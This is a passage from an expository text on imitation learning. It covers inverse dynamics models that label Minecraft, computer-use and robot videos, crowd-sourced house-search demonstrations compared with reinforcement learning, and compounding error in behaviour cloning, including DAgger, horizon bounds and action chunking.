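Like the chore videos, most recordings of human behaviour don't include the actions a policy would copy. A video of someone playing Minecraft shows a tree falling but not which buttons the player pressed. An *inverse dynamics model* is a network that estimates each missing action from the frames before and after it.

Inferring an action from the video before and after it is much easier than predicting what a person will do next. If a tree slides towards the left of the screen, the player has probably turned right, and the reason for turning doesn't matter. A policy receives only past frames, so it also has to infer what the person wants and how to achieve it, as OpenAI explained when it announced the Minecraft project. An inverse dynamics model can therefore learn from a fairly small set of recordings with known actions, then label a much larger collection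 of videos for a policy to copy.

Baker and colleagues were the first to do this on a very large scale. They hired contractors through the freelancing site Upwork for $20 an hour and, for most of the work, told them to play as usual while software recorded the screen, keys and mouse. They trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play, which cost about $40,000 to collect. On recordings not used in training, the model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

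The researchers also found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online. Much of it was unsuitable because it came from other versions of the game or had logos and players' faces on screen. Five workers on Mechanical Turk sorted sample images for a cent per image, and the researchers used a classifier trained on 8,800 of these images to cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. The workers' sorting cost $319.96, half of it in Amazon fees.

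The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining video in overlapping clips of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The team kept only the predictions for the middle 64 frames of each clip, so that almost every prediction was based on frames both before and after it. They then trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the predicted actions, using the ordinary behaviour cloning loss.

The trained agent could chop down trees, cut the logs into planks and occasionally build a crafting table, which is a type of workbench. Making one from scratch takes a proficient player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. The agent averaged 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further training on about 420 hours of recordings of contractors building houses raised the rate of crafting 59-fold, and the agent began to make wooden and stone tools.

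Reinforcement learning then improved an imitator that had trained further on videos of the early game. The resulting agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts, compared with 12% for people given the same goal. An agent trained by reinforcement learning from a random start never learned to collect logs reliably, so in this case imitation supplied the early successes that trial and error needed.

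Baker and colleagues also tested whether using the video was worthwhile. Smaller policies trained directly on up to 1,000 hours of contractor play built no crafting tables. Policies built them only after training on more than 5,000 hours of labelled video. The online players may have differed from the contractors in other ways, so quantity may not explain the whole gain. Buying 70,000 hours of play at $20 an hour would have cost $1.4 million. In a separate test, an inverse dynamics model trained on only 100 hours of play, which would cost $2,000, produced labels about as useful as the full version's.

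### Games, computers and robots since 2025

The Minecraft model could label only Minecraft. *D2E (2025)* describes a single inverse dynamics model that can infer actions in many games, including games absent from its training data. The model was trained on 267 hours of play from 29 PC games, according to the model card for open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*.

Yue and colleagues measured how much guessed action labels help when real ones are scarce. They trained one policy on a tenth of their labelled recordings and another on the same tenth plus public video with guessed labels. They scored the policies by perplexity, which measures how well a policy predicts the recorded actions. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. Adding the video improved the best score from 1.40 to 1.08, though training on the full set of real labels did better still. The team warns that such scores may not reflect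 how well a policy plays.

Overall accuracy can also hide an inverse dynamics model's failures on rare actions, as Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pixels to Keys*. If players press a key in one frame out of 200, a model that never detects the press is still right about that key in 99.5% of frames. Pillai and colleagues recommend scoring each key separately and giving rare keys as much weight in the total as common ones.

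Magne and colleagues found videos in which players show their actions by displaying a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed. A network trained to read these pictures identified buttons with 96% accuracy. The team covered the pictures in the training videos because the policy could otherwise have learned to read the actions from them.

The method has been applied to far more video of computer use than the 70,000 hours used for Minecraft. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* (2026) describes an inverse dynamics model trained on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings. The company used it to label 11 million hours of video and trained a policy called FDM-1 on part of that video. In tests of mouse control, policies trained on the predicted actions outperformed those trained on the contractors' recorded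 actions. The larger amount of video could explain this even if the predictions were no more accurate than the records, because training on the contractor data soon began to repeat the same recordings. Typing improved more slowly with the predicted labels, which the company attributes to errors in them.

Some computer actions have no immediate visible effect. Pressing the keys for "copy" changes nothing on the screen, and the evidence appears only when the person pastes the text, perhaps minutes later. To detect such actions, Standard Intelligence gives its model long stretches of video from before and after each action. *Watch and Learn (2026)*, another system that learns from videos of people using computers, doesn't handle keyboard shortcuts. According to the model card for p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, the model may miss actions that have no visible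 effect, or report ones that didn't happen.

Such gaps in the labels matter more than occasional random mistakes. If a few labels are wrong at random, the correct action will usually still be the most common one for a given view, so the policy can learn it. But if the labels never include "copy", the policy has no example of copying to learn from, however much video it receives.

An inverse dynamics model can help train robots on the chore videos that people film at home. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On (2026)* describes software that converts a video of a person into one that appears to show a robot doing the same task. An inverse dynamics model trained on teleoperated demonstrations then estimates the robot's joint movements. The model estimated wrist position less accurately than tracking the person's hand did, so the researchers corrected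 the wrist position and used the model's estimates only for the fingers.

Other projects use generated video. *VeriTouch (2026)* cites DreamGen as an example, which generates a video of a robot doing a task from a picture and a written instruction, then estimates the robot's actions. Because nobody performs the task, the video may show a movement that would fail on a real robot. *VeriTouch* therefore screens its own generated images and touch readings before an inverse dynamics model labels them with actions.

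## Learning to search houses from Mechanical Turk workers

The house-search study by Ramrakhya and colleagues is a cleaner test of imitation than the Minecraft work, in which agents mostly copied guessed actions from players pursuing their own goals. Every worker in the house-search study had a stated target, the actions were real key presses, and other researchers had already trained robots on the same task by reinforcement learning.

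The workers completed about 80,000 searches and, in a second task, moved about 12,000 objects. In the follow-up study *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) reported that the searches took about 2,894 hours of work and cost about $50,000. That is roughly two minutes and 63 cents per search.

Workers could take as many steps as they liked, and about 11% of the searches took more than the 500 a robot is allowed. People also searched in very different ways. When the team asked 20 people to find a cabinet from the same starting point, they went to different cabinets, and some who chose the same cabinet took different routes to it.

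For comparison, the team had software compute the shortest route to the nearest target, using a complete map of the building. These routes averaged 67 steps, against 243 for the workers. Someone following a shortest route would see about a third of the building's floor area, whereas the workers saw about two thirds. The workers' recordings therefore consist mostly of searching for the object rather than walking up to it.

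### A simple network

At each step, the network received a colour picture, the distance to each visible surface, the robot's position relative to its starting point and the type of object to find. A separate image model labelled the objects in the picture and calculated how much of the view the target filled. The network combined all this with a running memory of earlier steps, but had no explicit map or route planner.

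The robot had more sensors than its demonstrators, who saw only the colour picture. In tests with 35,000 demonstrations, its success rate was 31.6% with the object labels, 22.7% without them and 0% with no visual input.

### Results in unfamiliar houses

The team tested its policies in buildings it had not used for training, all from Matterport3D, a collection of scans of real buildings. According to *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026), the test consisted of 2,195 searches in 11 buildings for 21 types of object, including small or easily confused ones such as cushions, towels and chests of drawers.

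An imitator trained on 70,000 human demonstrations succeeded 35.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for people. The best reinforcement learner, from *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (Ye, Batra and colleagues, 2021), succeeded 34.6% of the time. It received rewards for exploring and for approaching the target, and also trained on side tasks such as predicting how much of the building it had covered. Three other reinforcement learners scored between 20.0% and 28.4%.

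The imitator also took long routes. A standard measure of efficiency scores each success as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and each failure as zero. The average was 42.5% for people, 10.2% for the imitator and 7.9% for the best reinforcement learner. Dividing these averages by the success rates gives the average efficiency of successful searches, about 45% for people and 29% for the imitator.

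An imitator trained on 114,000 computed shortest routes succeeded 4.4% of the time, while one trained on 35,000 human demonstrations, with a similar total number of steps, succeeded 31.6% of the time. The computed routes depended on a map that the imitator didn't have.

The 2023 study repeated this comparison in a newer collection of scans called HM3D, using 77,000 new demonstrations from Mechanical Turk. It also added a third source of data, software that explored the nearest unvisited area until it detected the target, then went straight there. With about 12 million steps from each source, agents that imitated people succeeded 64.1% of the time, compared with 44.9% for those that imitated the exploring software and 6.4% for those that imitated shortest routes. Both kinds of exploration therefore helped a lot, and human exploration helped more. Increasing the software's demonstrations beyond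 about 70,000 brought no consistent gain.

In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained an imitator to search houses without human demonstrations, although the earlier results had made these look essential. The imitator learned from 100,000 computed shortest routes through 10,000 artificially generated houses, and it found its target 57% of the time in new houses. It looked into rooms and retraced its steps, although no training route did either. With the same number of routes but only 100 houses, success fell to 43.5%. Training on routes from software that explored, instead of shortest routes, gave 46.5% success, so demonstrating exploration brought no benefit in this setting.

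The success rates of the two projects aren't comparable, because the simulators, houses and robots were different. Ehsani and colleagues also used a newer type of network and much better image recognition. In a version trained on four tasks at once, switching to an older image model reduced success at finding objects from 55.0% to 19.6%. They didn't train on human searches, so human data might have worked better still. But their results suggest that imitating shortest routes failed in the earlier studies partly because those studies used weaker networks and few buildings (the 70,000 Matterport3D demonstrations came from just 56).

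### Four attempts for one

The imitator, trained on 70,000 human demonstrations, slightly outperformed the best reinforcement learner, which had made 240,000 attempts of its own. Ramrakhya and colleagues concluded that one human demonstration was worth about four attempts gathered by the robot, a ratio they called an "exchange rate".

The imitator's lead of 0.8 percentage points is about 18 searches out of 2,195. If the two policies were equally good and every search were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. The searches covered only 11 buildings, which adds to the uncertainty. The team also saved several versions of the imitator during training and reported the one that did best in these same buildings, which tends to inflate its score. A policy trained on all 80,000 demonstrations scored 33.8%, slightly below the reinforcement learner.

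The Habitat Challenge, a public competition with separate test buildings, provides better evidence. The imitator scored 27.8% there, and the reinforcement learner scored 24.5%. Together, the two tests suggest that the imitator was at least about as good as the reinforcement learner.

The exchange rate is a reasonable rough figure. Dividing 240,000 by 70,000 gives 3.4. With 50,000 demonstrations, the imitator scored 32.4%, below the reinforcement learner. If the break-even point lies between 50,000 and 70,000 demonstrations, the rate is between 3.4 and 4.8. But the rate applies to only one pair of systems at one level of performance, and it depends on the unit. When experience is counted in distinct steps instead of attempts, the imitator needed about one-seventh as much as the reinforcement learner.

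The rate is also a poor guide to cost. A robot's attempt in a simulator uses only computer time, while each demonstration cost about 63 cents on top of the computing. Imitation did not make training faster either, because the network had to go through the same demonstrations about 21 times.

### Peeking into rooms

The team sampled 300 searches by each policy and measured how often certain habits appeared. A "peek" meant going back to the previous room after about ten steps in a new one. An exhaustive search meant seeing at least 75% of the floor area. A direct finish meant ten forward moves in a row within the last 15 steps before reaching the target.

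| Share of searches with each habit | People | Imitator of people | Reinforcement learner | Imitator of shortest routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeking into a room | 13.8% | 19.6% | 9.7% | 3.0% |
| Turning in place to look around | 5.1% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Exhaustive search | 52.1% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 10.1% |
| Direct finish | 23.6% | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Most of these figures have margins of error of two to seven points. The difference in exhaustive search between the imitator and the reinforcement learner could easily be due to chance, but the differences in peeking and turning are harder to dismiss as chance. Nobody had written a reward for either habit. The imitator also stood idle and looked around, as the workers did. A person may stop to decide where to go next, but a network can learn to pause without doing any planning.

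The imitator learned to explore about as much of a house as people did, seeing 72% of the floor area on average, but it found the target well under half as often. Some of that exploration may even have resulted from failure, since a robot that walks past the chair it is looking for without recognising it will keep going and see more of the house.

The failures the team describes fit this explanation. Some searches ended just outside the one-metre limit, and in others the robot pushed against an obstacle or circled several objects of the right type until it ran out of steps. In the 2023 study, Ramrakhya and colleagues examined 592 failures of a later policy, which had also trained by reinforcement learning. In 20% of them the target was in view but the robot didn't go to it, and in 21% it failed to reach another floor. Only about 6% came from going in circles or exploring badly. In another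 27%, the robot reached a correct object, but the search counted as a failure because nobody had labelled that object in the scan.

Unlabelled objects may also make the comparison with people a little unfair. The robot's attempt ended the first time it decided to stop, but a worker who stopped at an unlabelled chair may have been able to continue to another one, because the website accepted only successful searches. This could explain part of the gap between the robot's 35.4% and people's 93.7%, but it is very unlikely to explain most of it.

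### Moving objects

In the object-moving task, a worker might have to put a toy aeroplane on a set of wooden blocks. The team tested how an agent trained to imitate these demonstrations performed in three increasingly unfamiliar situations.

| Test | People | Imitator of people | Imitator of shortest routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in new positions | 89.1% | 17.5% | 1.7% |
| New pairings of object and destination | 86.1% | 15.1% | 1.1% |
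| New houses | 94.9% | 8.3% | 0.2% |

New pairings of objects and destinations made little difference to the imitator's success, so it had learned something about each separately. Its success fell by about half in new houses. People did better there than in the other two tests, which suggests that the new houses weren't harder. The drop more likely happened because the training demonstrations came from only seven houses.

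Reinforcement learning scored 0% on this task despite generous partial credit. The policy could earn 5.5 points for finishing, 2 for a successful grab or release, 1.5 for first seeing the object, and smaller amounts for exploring. It lost 3.5 points for dropping the object more than two metres from its destination. Over 100 million steps, it learned to pick up objects it came across, but then didn't search for the destination. It never completed the task during training, so it never received the 5.5 points.

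### More data and other data

The agents' success at finding objects rose steadily as the team increased the number of demonstrations from 4,000 to 70,000, and it had not levelled off by then. The team chose its training settings using the smallest datasets, so the largest ones might have helped more with better settings.

Doubling the data from 35,000 to 70,000 demonstrations raised the success rate by only 3.8 points. If each further doubling added as much, reaching 50% success would take about a million demonstrations and cost over $600,000 at the original price. This projection is crude, but it shows how far the imitator was from human performance.

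Other kinds of data had small and uncertain effects. The team replaced 10,000 of the 70,000 demonstrations with searches from Gibson, another collection of building scans, and success fell from 35.4% to 33.9%. In a separate test with 50,000 demonstrations, the team included 10,000 searches for objects placed at random, which workers could find only by looking everywhere. Success rose from 32.4% to 33.2%. Chance could explain either change. The increase is the same size as the imitator's lead over reinforcement learning, which is also uncertain.

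### Real homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, put a version of the imitator on a real robot and tested it 60 times in six homes. It succeeded 23% of the time. A system with a separate object detector, map and route planner succeeded 90% when it used a learned rule to decide where to look, and 80% when it went to the nearest unexplored area.

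The imitator had scored 48% in simulation. The study's headline figure of 77% is for a version also trained with reinforcement learning, and the team didn't use that version in these 60 tests. Gervet and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the difference between simulated and real pictures, which the imitator had to interpret directly. The robot often detected the target and then failed to stop near it. It also went back to places it had already searched, which a system with a map can more easily avoid.

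### Object search in 2026

Robots now search considerably better, but the Matterport3D test is still far from solved. *SkillNav* (2026) reports success rates on it of 48.3% for its own system and 50.8% for another, MerNav, neither of which was trained specifically on object search. The HM3D test is easier, with only six common types of object, and *SkillNav*'s system reaches 75.9% on one version of it. *GLAM* (2026) reports a 78.5% success rate for a system called BSC-Nav, but on only half of the HM3D test searches.

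Qwen-RobotNav, which did train on object search, scores 75.6% on HM3D. According to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), its two million training examples for this task came from software instead of people. The software moves through a building, picking a branch at random at each junction and turning back at dead ends, until it reaches the target. These routes include the exploration that shortest routes lack.

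Many of the test buildings also require the robot to use stairs, which caused about a fifth of the failures examined in 2023. *LERR-Nav* (2026) reports that about 65% of buildings in HM3D and 73% in Matterport3D have more than one floor.

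## How small copying errors accumulate

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations that demonstrators encountered, but the policy's own actions determine which situations it encounters. Suppose a robot arm reaching for a cup moves a centimetre too far to the left. No demonstrator reached for the cup from there, so the policy has to extrapolate from recordings of slightly different positions. Its next action will probably be a little worse than usual, which takes the arm further from the recorded positions and makes another error more likely. Eventually the gripper may close on the air beside the cup, and the policy has no example of what to do next.

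*Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters. *Compounding error* is the growth in errors that follows.

### A 1% error rate

Suppose an imitator chooses the wrong action 1% of the time, and the task takes 100 steps. If it recovers from every error immediately, it takes one wrong step on average. If its first error instead leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong, the chance that step *t* is wrong is 1 − 0.99^*t*. Adding up these chances over 100 steps gives about 37 wrong steps on average.

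The gap widens as tasks get longer. Over 200 steps, the imitator that recovers takes two wrong steps, and the one that never recovers takes about 114. With an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the second imitator's wrong steps, from 4.9 to 18.8.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit of this kind for behaviour cloning. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

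extra cost compared with the demonstrator ≤ *T*²ε

where *T* is the number of steps, and ε is the chance that the policy chooses differently from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator reached. Some tasks come close to this limit, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. For a 1% error rate over 100 steps the limit is 100, which means that every step could be wrong.

Later that year, with Geoffrey Gordon, they gave a better limit for policies whose errors people can correct. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that

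extra cost ≤ *uT*ε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the limit grows only in proportion to *T*. If one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit grows with *T*² again.

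### Labelling the imitator's own mistakes

To use the second limit, engineers need a policy that makes few errors in the situations it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and engineers train a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and software records every situation it reaches.
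3. The person labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add the new labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the procedure keeps the policy that performs best on a validation test. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to *T*. The proof assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss generally doesn't have this shape, so the guarantee is only a guide for modern policies.

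Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. With plain behaviour cloning, recording more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the person's laps were nearly identical and the imitator learned little from them about recovering. DAgger collected one lap per round, or about 1,000 labelled pictures, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

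Their second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a cloned Mario often got stuck against one. More recordings of the planner didn't help here either, whereas DAgger collected examples of Mario being stuck and of what the planner would do to get him out.

DAgger is awkward to run with a crowd. Workers on a site like Mechanical Turk record a task and leave, but DAgger needs people to label new data after every round of training. Labelers also have to say how far they would push a joystick without seeing the kart respond, which is harder than steering it. If a different worker labels each round, one may want to pass an obstacle on the left and the next on the right. With a physical robot, a half-trained policy also has to run in a real room, where it will make mistakes.

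CrowdMAPS came close to this kind of labelling, but its helpers chose actions for scenes from an expert's recordings. Rebuilding scenes that the imitator had reached would make the system much like DAgger, though it would require running the robot and recruiting helpers repeatedly.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For over a decade, many researchers took the *T*² limit to mean that behaviour cloning was unsuited to long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the number of steps, or *horizon*, can drop out altogether under four conditions:

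- Engineers train the policy with the usual logarithmic loss.
- The set of policies that training can choose from includes the demonstrator's own policy.
- The total reward for one attempt lies between 0 and some number *R* that doesn't grow with the horizon.
- The complexity of the set of policies doesn't grow with the horizon either. This is usually true if the same network chooses the action at every step.

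For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall in reward ≤ 8*R* log(2*N*/δ) / *n*

where *N* is the number of candidate policies and *n* is the number of demonstrations. Suppose success earns 1 point, there are a million candidate policies, and engineers have 10,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the imitator's success rate is then at most 1.4 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

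This is consistent with the calculation of 37 wrong steps, which assumed that the error rate per step stays at 1% however long the task is. Foster and colleagues instead consider the chance of any error in a whole attempt. Until the first error, the imitator and the demonstrator follow the same path, so this chance is the same whether one measures it on the demonstrator's attempts or the imitator's. Under the four conditions, this chance depends on the number of complete demonstrations, not their length.

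If the demonstrator's choices vary, as a crowd's do, the shortfall still doesn't depend on the horizon, but it shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*. Halving it generally takes about four times as many demonstrations. The third condition also matters, because if every step can earn a point, the total reward grows with the horizon, and so does the number of demonstrations needed. That number grows in proportion to the horizon for a consistent demonstrator and can grow with the square of the horizon for one whose choices vary.

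Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, no method of querying the demonstrator can improve on these guarantees in general. They expect querying to help with particular problems, but note that it can be "costly or infeasible".

Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory, as longer tasks didn't make the imitators noticeably worse. But the demonstrators were neural networks with the same design as the imitators, which guaranteed the second condition. That condition may not hold when the demonstrators are a crowd of people. If even the best available policy disagrees with the demonstrator at some fraction of steps, the error can again be multiplied by the length of the task.

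Crowd workers also make slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an imitator that aims to perform as well as the demonstrator would without them, and proves that in the worst case, the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. If 5% of actions are random slips, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain none, and the growth factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200. Asking the same error-prone demonstrator what to do in situations the imitator reaches, as DAgger does, avoids this exponential growth. That makes DAgger more attractive for crowd workers, although they are also the hardest demonstrators to bring back.

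### Steering angles instead of key presses

An imitator that chooses among six keys can match the worker's key exactly on most steps, but one that outputs a joint angle will almost always be slightly off. A guarantee based on the chance of an exact match is therefore of little use for joint angles, where the result depends on whether small differences shrink or grow over time.

Suppose an arm adds a new error of a hundredth of a millimetre at every step. If the motion shrinks existing errors by 10% a step, the total never exceeds a tenth of a millimetre. If the motion enlarges them by 10% a step, the first error alone grows to about 14 centimetres in 100 steps.

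In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that an imitator's error when it acts can be exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the demonstrator's recordings, even in apparently safe conditions. In their examples, the system settles down by itself after a disturbance, and the demonstrator is smooth and completely consistent. The imitator is also smooth, chooses actions from the current state alone, and adds the same amount of randomness everywhere. The result applies to any method that learns such an imitator only from the demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice.

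The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Each has its own demonstrator, whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would be a poor copy of either demonstrator. Any smooth policy the learner picks makes small errors grow in at least one of the two systems.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identified ways to avoid this accumulation of errors. The imitator can use action chunking or a diffusion policy, whose randomness varies with the situation, or it can learn from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. In a simulation of their difficult system, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. However, every trained policy eventually did worse than sending no commands at all.

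The theorem proves that such systems exist but doesn't show how common they are. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested had continuous actions too, and their imitators performed about as well on long walks as on short ones.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks of actions prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems that settle by themselves. Many robot arms nearly do, because a fast inner controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position.

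Chunking isn't enough if the system is unstable without constant correction. Simchowitz and colleagues had shown that no method can reliably learn to control such a system from ordinary demonstrations alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore added random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the demonstrator's next actions show how to return. In a simulated running task, with enough noise, this method worked about as well as DAgger.

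Adding noise to the demonstrator's controls would suit a crowd better than DAgger, because each worker could finish in one session. The noise has the same purpose as the sideways-shifted road pictures Pomerleau made for the van, but the corrections come from the demonstrator instead of geometry. However, the theory assumes that the demonstrator's action depends only on the current state, and a person whose controls keep jerking may react late or overcorrect.

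### Unlimited demonstrations

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, published in October 2026, Park and Levine tested whether unlimited demonstrations would eliminate compounding error in software that imitates human demonstrators, as they would if the only cause were a shortage of data. Their benchmark, OCBench, has 28 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as stacking blocks, moving the disks of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle and putting objects in a drawer.

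Earlier scripted demonstrators tended to move at full speed or add random jitter, and imitating them didn't reproduce several problems researchers had seen with human data. Park and Levine's scripts instead choose random waypoints and join them with smooth curves. They vary the grasp, the speed and the order of the work, and occasionally make a mistake and recover. Each movement follows a plan, so consecutive actions are closely related, as they are when a person moves.

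The simulator can produce up to 200,000 steps a second on a single graphics processor. In the unlimited-data experiments, it generated 25,000 new demonstrations for every 100,000 training steps and discarded the old ones, so neither a small dataset nor memorisation could explain a policy's failure.

The first odd result came from fixed datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 demonstrations. The policy's loss on recordings held back from training reached its lowest point and then kept rising, which engineers normally take as a sign to stop. But the policy succeeded substantially more often at the end of training than when the loss was lowest.

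More data could also make a policy slightly worse. On a one-block task, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did a little better than those trained on 50,000 from the same scripts. The same happened on a second task with 10,000 and 30,000 demonstrations. The team averaged over four separately drawn datasets of each size, so one lucky sample probably doesn't explain the difference.

Park and Levine considered three hypotheses:

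- **The loss measures the wrong thing.** The policies used flow matching, and the squared distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones did track success better than the flow-matching loss. But this distance levelled off while success was still rising, and it didn't account for the advantage of the smaller dataset.
- **The network is too small for the larger dataset.** Networks four times as large, with 540 million adjustable numbers, showed the same reversal, so limited capacity isn't a sufficient explanation.
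- **Memorising keeps the policy near familiar ground.** A policy that closely follows the most similar recording may drift less than one that blends many. This is still possible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

A further experiment supports the general idea behind the third hypothesis. Park and Levine gave policies the same information about the robot and the objects but changed the scale of some of the numbers. With unlimited data, the policies predicted held-back recordings almost equally well but had very different success rates. The team then used the script to make a new plan from each situation a policy had reached, and compared the policy's action with that plan. Errors measured this way tracked success better than errors on the recordings.

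DAgger tries to reduce this accumulated error. A script can label millions of situations, but a crowd worker would have to label them one by one.

### Why chunking helps

In these experiments, the largest effect came from choosing actions in chunks instead of one at a time. On a one-block task and a one-disk version of the Hanoi puzzle, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, while policies that chose 25 actions at once, enough for half a second, worked. Both had unlimited data, and the simulator paused while they computed, so slow computation wasn't the reason.

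The traditional explanation for why chunking helps is that the policy makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this with *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot observed several steps earlier. Delayed policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so they should fail if the traditional explanation is right.

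| Success rate in simulation | One step at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 varied tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay was better than chunking. Lazzati and colleagues say one reason an old observation can be useful is that people's actions depend on what they were doing a moment ago. For example, a demonstrator opening a drawer often stops at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy given only the current observation can't determine how long it has waited, so it may pull too early. If it is also given an observation of the arm approaching the handle, it can learn when to end the pause.

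The other reason is that errors have had less time to compound in an earlier observation, so it is more likely to resemble the recordings. The team proved that in the worst case, errors can grow by a factor of 2^*H* over *H* steps for a policy that uses the present observation. With chunks or a delay of *k* steps, the limit is about (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*). For 100 steps and a *k* of 10, this reduces the factor from about 10^30 to 26 billion. Both factors are too large to offer a practical guarantee, but the improvement is the same for delays as for chunks, so it doesn't come from making fewer decisions.

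A fixed delay performed much worse than chunking on the tool task. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to an effect like averaging the predictions of several models. In a chunk, the first action relies on a fresh observation and the last on an old one, so the policy learns several ways of predicting each action. Choosing the delay at random at every step uses all of them, and this closed most of the gap. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays matched or beat chunking over 50 trials per task.

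Random delays also made step-by-step control work in Park and Levine's experiments, although chunks still did better. Their robot receives 50 commands a second, and Lazzati and colleagues had found that delays stop working as well as chunks at about that rate. A person's decision spans several commands at that speed, and a chunk keeps those commands together.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the demonstrator's memory matters by comparing scripted demonstrators with and without memory. Imitators of demonstrators without memory generally did best when they looked again after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, changing the demonstrator had a much larger effect on the best chunk length than using a variant of DAgger to reduce compounding error.

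In a similar test, Park and Levine made their script form a new plan at every step. The advantage of chunking shrank but didn't disappear, which suggests that memory and compounding error both contribute to it. The balance probably depends on the task and the amount of data. Zeng and colleagues suspect that an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues, favouring compounding error as the explanation, partly reflected a small training set.

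Chunking prevents a robot from reacting if the cup slips partway through a chunk. A longer history could give the policy the memory it lacks while still letting it look again at every step. Zeng and colleagues found that with enough history, the policies that reacted fastest performed best. In Park and Levine's tests, half a second of history made policies better at predicting recorded actions but could lower their success rate, even with unlimited data. The two teams used different networks, and Zeng and colleagues had modified theirs to handle long histories. A network given a history may also learn to repeat its previous action, a form of causal confusion.

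## Information the demonstrator had and the imitator lacks

Compounding error starts when an imitator copies the demonstrator imperfectly. An imitator can also fail when it copies as well as possible, because the demonstrator acted on information that the imitator doesn't have.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot is in a hallway with two closed doors and a cup behind one of them. The demonstrator knows which room the cup is in and walks straight there. The cup is on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half. The hallway looks the same in both cases, so the policy with the lowest possible loss gives each door a probability of 50%. A robot that follows this policy goes to the correct room half the time.

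If the imitator picks the wrong room, it has no example to follow, because in every recording the person who opens a door finds the cup and doesn't turn back. More recordings of this kind wouldn't help, and with ten doors the success rate would be 10%.

A demonstrator who didn't know where the cup was would open one door at random and, if the cup wasn't there, try the other. This is slower, averaging 1.5 rooms instead of one, but a robot that copied it and remembered which door it had tried would find the cup every time.

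The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for long tasks doesn't apply when the demonstrator knows where the cup is and the imitator sees only the hallway. It assumes that the demonstrator's own policy is one that training can choose, but a policy based only on a view of the hallway can't depend on where the cup is.

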